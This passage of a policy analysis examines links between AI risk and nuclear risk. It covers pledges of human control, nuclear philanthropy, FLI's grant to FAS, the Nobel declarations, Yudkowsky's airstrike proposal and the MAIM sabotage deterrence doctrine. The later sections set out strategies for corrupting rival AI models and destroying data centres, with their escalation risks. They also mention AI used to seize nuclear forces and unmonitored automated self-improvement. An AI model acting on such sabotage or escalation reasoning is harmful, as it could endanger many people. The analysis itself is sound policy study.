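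Politics still matters more than software in most of these scenarios. A false alarm is unlikely to start a war between countries that have no quarrel, and better relations would reduce the danger from every route. Governments can rarely repair a hostile relationship quickly, but they could require a second source of information for warning systems within a few years.

The disagreement also affects what an AI organisation can usefully do. Its staff know a lot about how models fail, so they can help design tests or explain why two AI systems may make the same mistake, but they have no special advantage in negotiating limits on missiles. If the main danger comes from those weapons, FLI could do more good by supporting arms-control specialists than by developing its own proposals.

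### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar statements. Russian officials seem to hold a similar view, but Russia has not joined the diplomatic initiatives on the subject.

The Biden–Xi statement was a useful first step because China publicly joined the United States in accepting the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both leaders gave up little, though, since neither was likely to want a machine to decide. The statement also covered only the decision to use the weapons, and AI is more likely to cause trouble in the warnings and advice that lead up to it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, discussed the agreement in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which presents it as only a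 starting point.

Nobody can verify such a promise from outside, but FLI's 2023 review quotes an American government commission that thought it could still be worthwhile. If each country is tempted to automate because it fears that the others will, even an unverifiable promise may reduce the temptation. This works only while the countries have some trust in one another, and that trust is weakest in a crisis.

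American law does not go much further. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several House members proposed a bill to ban federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which did become law, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This covers the steps that follow a president's order, but not the AI advice a president may receive beforehand.

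Kimball considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. The 
phrase could describe an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation or a president who spends 20 minutes questioning advisers about separate reports from satellites and radar. FLI's 2023 review suggests a stricter standard, under which people must be central to deciding whether to attack, when, how, and which targets to hit. Even this standard would allow AI to filter the information people use to make those decisions.

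Kimball wants the nuclear powers to discuss technical barriers that would stop an AI system from escalating a conflict. He would also require military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. These measures are more specific than a promise of human control, but they would require governments to reveal something about their most secret systems. Nobel laureates and technology experts who met in Rome in July 2026 also called for action.

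Governments still preferred general promises that autumn. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, though Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that they set no timetable. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who merely approved a machine's choice would count as involved.

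## Money and alliances between the two fields

Limiting AI in nuclear command systems requires persuading the officials and officers who run them, and few AI organisations know such people. Nuclear organisations do, but they have lost one of their largest donors, so the two fields have something to exchange. Donors worried about AI and other existential risks have brought new money, while nuclear specialists have experience of arms control, contacts in several governments and a reputation built over decades.

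### What nuclear organisations can offer

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants on both AI and nuclear weapons. According to its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers shapes nuclear policy. A retired ambassador may have worked with half of these people, and so be able to reach them when an open letter with 100,000 signatures might not.

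In *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?* (2023), Adam Thomson and Paul Ingram tried to explain the value of such contacts to effective altruists. Thomson directed the European Leadership Network (ELN), whose members include former ministers and diplomats, and Ingram worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They claimed that ELN and its Asia-Pacific sister network could reach decision-makers in every nuclear capital except perhaps Pyongyang. Their main example was a joint statement in January 2022 by the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They said ELN had played the leading role among non-governmental organisations in bringing it about. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and was soon making nuclear threats, so even a real success may do little to reduce the danger.

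Thomson and Ingram also thought that progress on nuclear weapons could help with AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rivalry between great powers drives most of the existential risk that humans create.
2. Great powers have negotiated about nuclear weapons for decades and know how to check a nuclear agreement.
3. Beijing, Moscow and Washington could achieve most of the possible reduction in nuclear risk by themselves.
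4. Success there would build the trust and habits they need for agreements on AI.

The second step looks weaker than it did in 2023, because New START has expired, the three governments have agreed on nothing to replace it, and experience has not been enough to make them negotiate. The last step has a little more support. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on their first limit for military AI, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both already wanted this in their nuclear policy, and the agreement has not yet led them to any limit on AI itself.

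### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

The MacArthur Foundation, a grant-maker based in Chicago, set up its nuclear programme in 1984. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* puts the total at nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a last set of grants. These came to more than $30 million between 2020 and 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*, and the recipients included the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and ELN.

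Alexandra Toma, who ran an association of peace and security donors, estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. MacArthur's share had averaged about $15 million a year. If nobody had replaced it, MacArthur's withdrawal would have cut the total by about a third, to $32 million. Longview expected to give about $10 million a year, which would bring the total back up to $42 million, about a tenth below the original level.

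Those figures rest on a forecast by one donor and assume that no other donor left. Thomson and Ingram mention that Warren Buffett had also withdrawn regular funding, so the fall may have been larger. Some people in the field have put MacArthur's share of the total at 45% or more, presumably because they counted different years or different kinds of grant.

The total also doesn't show which groups were hurt. Some that MacArthur supported had few other major donors, and its grants tended to be large, flexible and spread over several years, which let organisations hire people and try new things. Toma predicted with "very high confidence" a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but nobody seems to have counted how many specialists have left since. Most of the evidence from 2024 is testimony. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*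 reported that grantees thought nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties of the programmes MacArthur was closing. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had received some of the last grants, called the exit "disruptive".

In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon regretted the timing. He pointed out that there had never been four pairs of nuclear-armed rivals before, and that the United States was on bad terms with both Russia and China.

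A few people who advise donors think MacArthur may have left because decades of grants had achieved too little. Toma thought the record was good. Her recent examples of success were the Nuclear Security Summits, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and New START, and she thought non-governmental experts had contributed to all three. The Iran deal has since collapsed and New START has expired. That doesn't make them failures, since New START limited the two largest arsenals for 15 years, but donors in this field can fund a success and then see a government abandon it.

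Toma also compared the $42 million with the $63.4 billion a year that the United States government spends on nuclear weapons, about 1,500 times as much. The comparison shows how few people are paid to question official policy, but it is a poor measure of how much money they need, because studies and meetings cost far less than submarines.

### Who pays now

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation, now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It also takes part in the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of donors whose founding members are Founders Pledge, Longview and the foundation PAX sapiens.

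The consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 it chose 12 of them and awarded $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy says the applications included more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the awards covered about 8% of that amount. This suggests that the field lacks money more than ideas, although Longview is raising money for its own fund and has a reason to stress the shortage. The consortium held a second call in May.

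On the day of the awards, Carnegie also announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), that total includes its contributions to eight of the consortium's projects. Those contributions come to about $3 million, so without double counting, the two announcements are worth about $10.7 million.

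The overlap also suggests that Carnegie, which has funded nuclear work since 1983, paid for about 55% of the consortium's first round. It contributed $400,000 of the $440,000 for one project, which aims to improve crisis communications between nuclear rivals. The newer donors helped choose the projects and run the competition.

Longview still matters, partly because of its staff. Carl Robichaud, who directs its nuclear programme, ran nuclear grants at Carnegie for more than a decade. His colleague Matthew Gentzel worked on policy research at OpenAI and for the US government's commission on AI. Their fund pays for research, for training specialists and for unofficial talks between rival countries, which can continue when diplomats have stopped meeting. Its first area of interest is new military technology, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection".

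The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded nuclear work unrelated to AI. By June 2023, according to Thomson and Ingram, it was paying for scientific research on nuclear winter. This was sensible for an organisation concerned mainly with extinction, because nuclear winter is the most uncertain step between a large war and the end of humanity. But the research could also weaken FLI's case for working on both causes, because nuclear war would look less like an existential risk if the results showed that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than campaigners feared.

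### One grant from start to finish

FLI's best-documented grant to a nuclear organisation is the $1.5 million it gave in September 2024 to FAS, which had recently received one of MacArthur's last grants. FLI's grant was for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology, cyber security and military autonomy. It came to about $1 million a year, or some 2% of Toma's estimate of annual private giving to nuclear issues, and only part of it was for nuclear work.

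The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) promised research, fellowships, workshops with officials and experts, and a global summit in Washington in 2026. Max Tegmark of FLI said the power of AI systems was growing "unchecked". Jon Wolfsthal of FAS was more cautious, saying nobody fully understood "what AI will do for us or to us".

The project produced six reports. Two were about nuclear weapons and came out of the Washington roundtables on AI in nuclear command. The other four covered military integration, biological risks, cyber security and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. FAS then combined the work in *Converging Risks: AI and the Future of Global Security*, which it presented with FLI on 20 May 2026.

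In that report, FAS assessed each danger by threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a cyberattack on a warning system, the threat would be a capable attacker who wants to carry it out, the vulnerability would be a flaw in the system, and the consequence might be a false alarm in a crisis. Analysts who use this framework often multiply the three, so if AI raised each by a fifth, the total risk would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). This explains why FAS thinks AI can make several existing risks worse at once. But the method needs numbers that nobody has for nuclear war, and AI could also lower one of the three, for example by finding the flaw before an attacker does.

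The project ended with a gala at the International Spy Museum. More than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society came. A panel that included Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, was due to discuss the report. FAS gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the young campaigner Sneha Revanur, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up. All five received them for work on AI rather than nuclear weapons.

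No one has so far traced a change in law, military practice or government spending to the project, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) does not claim one. FAS says it invited several lawmakers with relevant bills, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, whose AI Guardrails Act would ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Edward Markey and others had proposed much the same ban in 2023, before the grant, so the idea did not come from FAS.

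This is a modest return on $1.5 million if the aim was legislation, but it may be a fair one if the aim was to introduce people to one another and put usable proposals on paper before Congress or the Pentagon wanted them. People outside the two organisations cannot easily tell whether that worked. The organisations could help by naming the officials' decisions they hoped to influence and reporting in a few years what happened to each.

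### AI and the Doomsday Clock

While FLI was paying for nuclear work, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was taking up AI. It introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947 as a symbol of nuclear danger, with midnight standing for catastrophe, and added climate change in 2007. Its statements now also cover biological threats and "disruptive technologies", a heading that includes AI. In January 2026, when the Clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight, Carnegie Corporation of New York cited nuclear risk and disruptive technologies as two of the Bulletin's main reasons for believing that disaster was closer than ever.

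The Bulletin has good reason to discuss AI, which affects nuclear command systems and might be dangerous by itself. But including AI has made the time on the Clock harder to interpret. If the danger from nuclear weapons fell and the danger from AI rose by the same amount, the hands would not move. Readers have to check the accompanying statement to find out which risk changed. The time was never a measurement, though, and the people who set the Clock have always used it to get attention.

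The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added climate change seven years before the Future of Life Institute existed, so donors who worry about AI did not start the move beyond nuclear weapons. Those donors may have encouraged the later attention to AI, but the technology itself would also have drawn interest.

### From Chicago to Rome

Nobel laureates have moved in the same direction. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross proposed a meeting on nuclear war after a group of laureates issued a warning at Mainau in Germany in 2024. The meeting took place at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. A year later, a larger assembly met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, and presented its conclusions in Rome.

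| | Chicago, July 2025 | Castel Gandolfo and Rome, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main organisers | Laureates, the Bulletin, Pugwash and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory | The same three institutions, with IPPNW, Catholic bodies, universities and peace groups |
| Participants | About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts | More than 200 laureates, nuclear and AI experts, and religious leaders |
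| AI companies | None named | People from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| FLI | Not named as an organiser | Not named as an organiser |
| Main demands on AI | Human control of nuclear command and more time for decisions | A treaty on AI in nuclear command, and ways to slow the most advanced AI development |
| Main demands on nuclear weapons | A successor to New START, no nuclear tests and limits on missile defence | Negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons by an agreed date |

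The Chicago meeting was a nuclear-field event. Its working sessions were open only to laureates and nuclear experts, according to the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* lists AI in nuclear command systems as one of eight subjects they discussed, along with missile defence, testing and weapons in space.

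The Chicago declaration has one paragraph on AI. Participants asked nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control and to give leaders more time to judge whether a warning was reliable. To reduce the risk of human error, they also asked every nuclear-armed state to require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, where the president alone can order a launch, this would be a bigger change than anything they requested on AI.

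IPPNW and the organisers of the Chicago assembly initiated the 2026 meeting. Several people were involved in both events. Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat, had spoken in Chicago about what religious communities could do for disarmament, and the foundation he leads handled the arrangements in Italy. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, had helped to organise the Chicago meeting. In Rome he told reporters that AI was developing "faster than humans can comprehend" (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

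Clarke also confirms that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. ZENIT's *Here Is What the Vatican Summit of Nobel Laureates, World Leaders* (2026) lists a dozen organising institutions, and FLI is not among them. Some FLI staff may have been among the 200 or so participants, but there is no published evidence that FLI shaped the meeting. The organisers also invited sceptics of the companies. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* describes a panel with the AI critic Gary Marcus, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, who had been prominent in the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines.

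The result was the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and for nuclear states to review how someone might use AI to take unauthorised control of their forces. On AI more generally, they said developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models do not follow them. They said no organisation should begin fully automated self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless it can monitor and stop the process. They also called on governments and companies to create the means for a coordinated slowdown.

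The word "reckless" is vague, so a government could sign such a treaty and describe everything it was already doing as careful. The rule that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch is clearer, but none of the nuclear powers openly claims the right to let a system make that decision.

The participants adopted the declaration together, but it does not commit the companies whose staff were present. Nikita Gryazin of ELN wrote that its value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Clarke reports both the declaration and the request without claiming that one led to the other, and the developers had plenty of their own reasons to make the request that month.

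The organisations have presented the Rome meeting differently. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) puts abolition in the title and adds only that the laureates were "noting" the risks of AI. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin's *AI for peace* (2026), in the Bulletin, gives the nuclear and AI arms races about equal weight. Being able to describe the alliance in both ways is useful to its members, but it leaves officials unsure which demand matters most.

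The older peace movement has taken up AI elsewhere too. The World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace, a separate series of meetings that began in 1999, chose AI as the theme of its December 2026 meeting in Rome. Before that meeting opened, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau named nuclear weapons, climate change and "now" AI as immediate existential threats, according to WLTV's *Preserving humanity in the age of AI*.

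### Whether donors steer nuclear experts towards AI

So far, there is little evidence in the grants that donors are pushing the whole nuclear field towards AI, although some nuclear specialists worry that they will have to write about it to get paid. None of the consortium's 12 project titles mentions AI, even though Longview supported most of the projects. One project will, however, use AI to simulate how crises escalate, and another covers emerging technologies in the rivalry between the United States and China. Space was a popular theme in that round, with three projects about weapons or escalation in orbit receiving nearly $1.4 million in total, a quarter of the round's funding.

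Carnegie's grants follow a similar pattern. Only one of the 20, $400,000 for a training programme at the Institute for Security and Technology, is mainly about bringing AI and nuclear policy together. It accounts for about 5% of the money. Princeton received twice as much for technical research on arms control.

An applicant may add a few pages on AI to please a donor without changing the title, so these lists cannot rule out that kind of pressure. The winning projects also show little about what the other 490 or so applicants proposed. The consortium has published an analysis of the applications, so outsiders could compare the subjects proposed in the first and later rounds. If AI proposals rose, donors would not necessarily be the reason, since specialists might have noticed that militaries were buying AI.

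FLI's grant to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was different because it paid for work on AI from the start. One person who worked on the project had begun in nuclear non-proliferation, and wrote in an article for FAS about arriving with a view of existential risk centred on nuclear weapons and leaving much more interested in how AI multiplies other dangers. This is a clear example for anyone who fears that funders steer the people they support. But people should change their minds when they learn something, and this was one employee writing for an organisation that had just taken the money. FAS also continued its nuclear work, and its analysts Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda were still estimating the world's arsenals in 2026.

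The two Nobel declarations are the best evidence that attention has shifted towards AI, but they also show that this need not weaken nuclear demands. AI took up one paragraph of the Chicago declaration and most of the Rome declaration a year later. The laureates' goal for nuclear weapons also became more ambitious. In Chicago they described elimination as the only way to end the risk, but asked mainly for smaller steps and did not mention the ban treaty. In Rome they supported the treaty by name and called for negotiations on elimination within a fixed period.

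The Chicago participants asked for specific action on nuclear tests, missile defence and weapons in space, a list that a diplomat could have used as an agenda. The Rome participants left all three out. Losing such detail may be the more realistic danger of combining the causes, since a document that has to satisfy physicists, cardinals, peace campaigners and AI researchers has less room for specific treaty proposals. But the two meetings differed in many ways, so nobody can attribute the changes to AI alone. IPPNW's presence, for example, could also explain the stronger language on abolition.

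Donors have probably had more influence on how the nuclear field describes its purpose. Toma suggested that funders could use MacArthur's exit to make the field "more oriented towards global catastrophic risks". A fund linked to Founders Pledge, which has long argued for this change, helped pay for her report. An organisation that follows this advice may shift its aim from preventing any use of nuclear weapons to preventing the largest wars, even if it never mentions AI. The two aims overlap a great deal, but the second gives less reason to work on preventing the use of a single bomb.

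### Two working cultures

Arguments between nuclear specialists and the newer donors are often about evidence. A donor who compares causes wants to know how much risk a grant will remove. A diplomat who has spent three years keeping Russian and American experts in the same room can't say, because nobody can observe a war that the talks helped to prevent. Donors may suspect that such meetings produce talk but no results. Nuclear specialists sometimes suspect that donors follow intellectual fashion and care more about the abstract survival of the species than about the safety of people alive today.

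Thomson and Ingram thought this favoured work that donors could measure. Their examples were FLI's research on nuclear winter and work by the charity ALLFED on feeding survivors, both of which they considered worthwhile. Neither directly makes war less likely. Thomson and Ingram proposed measuring diplomacy by whether particular steps had happened, such as a review of a country's safeguards or Russia's return to talks with Washington. Those steps are a fair test of whether diplomacy is progressing but, as the 2022 statement shows, a poor way to tell whether a particular network caused the progress.

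The two men had an interest in the answer, since ELN would benefit if effective altruists gave to networks like theirs. The donors' preference for measurable results also creates a bias, because it can favour modelling a war over trying to prevent one. Longview seems to have accepted part of the criticism. It funds unofficial talks and helped fund a $487,000 consortium award for an international dialogue on keeping nuclear weapons out of space.

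People who welcome the new donors reply that the field would otherwise shrink, and Toma's figures support them. Longview's expected $10 million would have replaced two-thirds of what MacArthur gave, and few other donors were offering anything similar. It is also better for a specialist to split the week between missiles and AI than to lose the job.

This defence works best for money that the nuclear field would not have received otherwise. FLI was unlikely to give FAS $1.5 million for work on Russian warheads, so the grant probably took only some staff time away from that work. The defence works less well if an established nuclear donor moves part of a fixed budget to AI, because other work then loses funding. Carnegie's grant for the AI training programme might be a small example.

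Not every loss is bad. Toma, who had once closed an organisation herself, thought donors sometimes kept weak groups going out of loyalty, with too little money to do anything useful. She wanted some of these groups to merge or wind down, so she would have seen little value in new grants that only preserved the same organisations.

The terms of a grant can matter as much as its size. MacArthur often let organisations decide how to spend its money, whereas FLI paid FAS for a defined project on AI. A group that replaces a flexible grant with a project grant of the same size can keep its staff but has less freedom to respond to events such as a treaty expiring or two nuclear-armed countries starting to fight. A donor who wanted the nuclear field's judgement as well as its contacts could fund the AI project and add some money without conditions.

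## How work on one cause can harm the other

An organisation that campaigns on both nuclear weapons and AI can harm one cause while trying to help the other. It may neglect one of them, back an AI policy that makes nuclear war more likely, or lose people's trust on one subject when it needs that trust on the other. Critics of both causes also complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people who are already suffering.

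### Divided effort

In an undated description on its podcast page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as risks without ranking them, though the only achievement it mentioned was a set of principles for AI. FLI now calls itself an AI think tank on its website, and nearly all its projects fit that label. In August 2026 it listed 33 projects, and only three of their descriptions mentioned nuclear weapons. Two of these projects, the film *Artificial Escalation* and policy advice on how AI could worsen other threats, deal with nuclear weapons where AI affects them. The third is the 2024 letter with The Elders.

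FLI also lists six of its proudest achievements, of which five are about AI and the sixth is the Future of Life Award. The list omits the 2017 campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. FLI still names nuclear war among its current concerns, so it has changed its emphasis without abandoning the subject. In neither description does FLI give a reason for the change, and the lists are not evidence of one.

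A discussion on an effective altruism forum shows why some people would prefer separate campaigns. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 post, summarises more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field. When a reader complained that all but three of its points were about AI, the author replied that, as far as he could tell, at least 60% of the movement's catastrophic-risk resources now went to AI or to problems that follow from it.

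Another reader thought it would be better to separate AI, biology and nuclear weapons than to advertise an event as about catastrophic risk and then talk mainly about one of them. The smaller causes would get more relevant attention, and the people working on each cause could choose their own strategy. The reader made an exception for work that compares the causes or helps them support one another, which would cover FLI's work on AI in nuclear command systems.

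A broad label can also hide a lack of funding for one cause. According to the same post, nuclear security was getting almost no money from the effective altruism movement, but a donor to a group that works on "catastrophic risk" might assume that some of the gift went to it. Narrow labels may also attract more people. The author had heard that talking directly about AI safety brought in more newcomers than talking about effective altruism, and that some organisers had switched for that reason.

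Kelly (2024), in *Three key misconceptions in the debate about AI and existential risk*, argues that one credible existential threat is already too many, so society has to deal with all of them in parallel. Kelly was an AI research fellow at Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. His argument is a good answer to someone who wants everyone to work on a single risk, but society could also deal with the risks in parallel by having one organisation work only on AI and another only on nuclear weapons.

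A better reason for working on both problems is that somebody has to notice when a solution to one makes the other worse. A group that thinks only about AI might not ask how its proposals would affect the chance of nuclear war.

FLI has probably done little harm to either cause by dividing its effort, since its nuclear campaign cost little and much larger organisations kept campaigning against nuclear weapons without it.

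### An AI halt at the risk of nuclear war

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered how his proposal might affect nuclear risk and accepted the danger. His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* appeared on 29 March 2023, according to Time's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* author page. A week earlier, FLI had published its letter calling for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought was far too short.

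He wanted governments to stop all large AI training runs worldwide, indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. They would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

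He also wrote that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He argued that nuclear-armed members of the agreement should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

The press coverage included Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline is a fair inference from how Yudkowsky ranked the two disasters, but it could leave readers thinking that he wanted to start a nuclear war. He answered such readings on Twitter, and a LessWrong commenter reposted his answers in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He said that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and that a country would not become a target merely by refusing to sign. If a country built a dangerous data centre,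 he thought others should destroy the building even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He thought they should announce this well in advance because, in his view, unclear commitments had helped to cause both world wars.

He also distinguished lawful force from violence, arguing that every law and treaty depends on force in the end and that it is more honest to admit this. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

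Osirak is an awkward precedent for lawful force, since the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack. Iraq, unlike Israel, had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal is most dangerous when the target has them.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends mainly on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose that bombing a data centre had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed five billion people, an expected toll of 500 million. If the AI project there had a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people, leaving it alone would have an expected toll of 4 billion, so the strike would be safer. If that chance were 1%, the expected toll of leaving it alone would be 80 million, and the strike would be much more dangerous. The expected tolls are equal at about 6%.

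One of the article's first readers, who put the risk from AI at about 1%, wrote that almost everyone would call its proposals deranged at that level of risk, but everyone would support them at 50% or more. Another replied that even a 1% risk would justify decades of safety research. That is reasonable, but unlike the article's proposals, safety research does not risk a nuclear war.

The calculation also favours Yudkowsky's case because it assumes one strike removes the danger. If a halt lasted for decades and needed ten such strikes, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 65%. He hoped a clear enough threat would make strikes unnecessary. This is a form of deterrence, and it could fail for the reasons nuclear campaigners give against deterrence, such as a false alarm or a rival who thinks the threat is a bluff.

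Yudkowsky called the plan a last resort and did not expect governments to adopt it. FLI's statement on superintelligence does not mention airstrikes. But anyone who calls for a worldwide prohibition has to decide what should happen to a nuclear-armed country that ignores it, and FLI's statement does not address this.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. In it they set out their version of deterrence by sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the idea against its critics. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

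1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons that overpowered its rivals, and might even disable their nuclear forces.
2. The rivals could not trust a promise that it would never do so.
3. They would be able to sabotage the project, because it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
4. Each country would therefore expect sabotage if it tried to build superintelligence alone, and would hold back.

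Sabotage could begin with hacking and the corruption of AI models. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), more extreme sabotage could include destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Earlier examples include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes, though of the three countries only North Korea had nuclear weapons with which to respond.

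MAIM and mutually assured destruction work differently.

| | Mutually assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes an attack | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the attack comes | Afterwards, as retaliation | Beforehand, as prevention |
| What a government has to detect | Missiles or explosions | Progress inside a company or laboratory |
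| What the target loses | Its cities and much of its population | Its AI project, at least for a time |

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government that cannot see how far a rival's AI programme has advanced might attack too early or wait too long. Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a country that gave in would lose its AI programme, and it would lose about as much if it ignored the threat and was attacked. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that such a standoff would never reach a stable equilibrium and would make miscalculation more likely.

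Researchers can draw the opposite policy lesson from the same nuclear history. Hatz cites a study in which Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could live in relative peace if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates a chance of about 25% that the threat or use of sabotage would slow AI. He considers the case in which the United States is ahead and China might attack. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies these three probabilities to get the 25%.

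The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The conflict might never go beyond hacking, but Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes assassinations, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes on AI sites and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy its electronics, though he considers the later steps much less likely. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that anyone recommending the policy should take the chance of escalation seriously.

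Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that governments would spy on and sabotage a threatening project even if nobody had named the practice. Their proposals are meant to make this spying and sabotage less chaotic. Governments would discuss which activities they could not tolerate, above all AI research that runs without people, and would begin with mild sabotage so that a rival had time to stop. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

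This is a strong reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but a weaker one to critics who want an agreement instead of threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that both deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of escalation. It expects deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build, but says the delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

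Delaney writes that people who want MAIM to work should favour remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can monitor them and use hacking instead of missiles. Weaker security would presumably also make theft easier. People who would rather the United States won the race should want the reverse, including a threat of severe retaliation.

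Some RAND analysts would rather lower the tension. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This strategy might reduce the risk of war, but it does not try to slow AI, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks superintelligence is the greater danger.

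An organisation that works on both causes could work on verification, ways to check what other countries' data centres are being used for. Delaney recommends research on this whether or not one supports MAIM. If verification worked, governments would have less reason to attack on a guess.

### The one-in-six estimate

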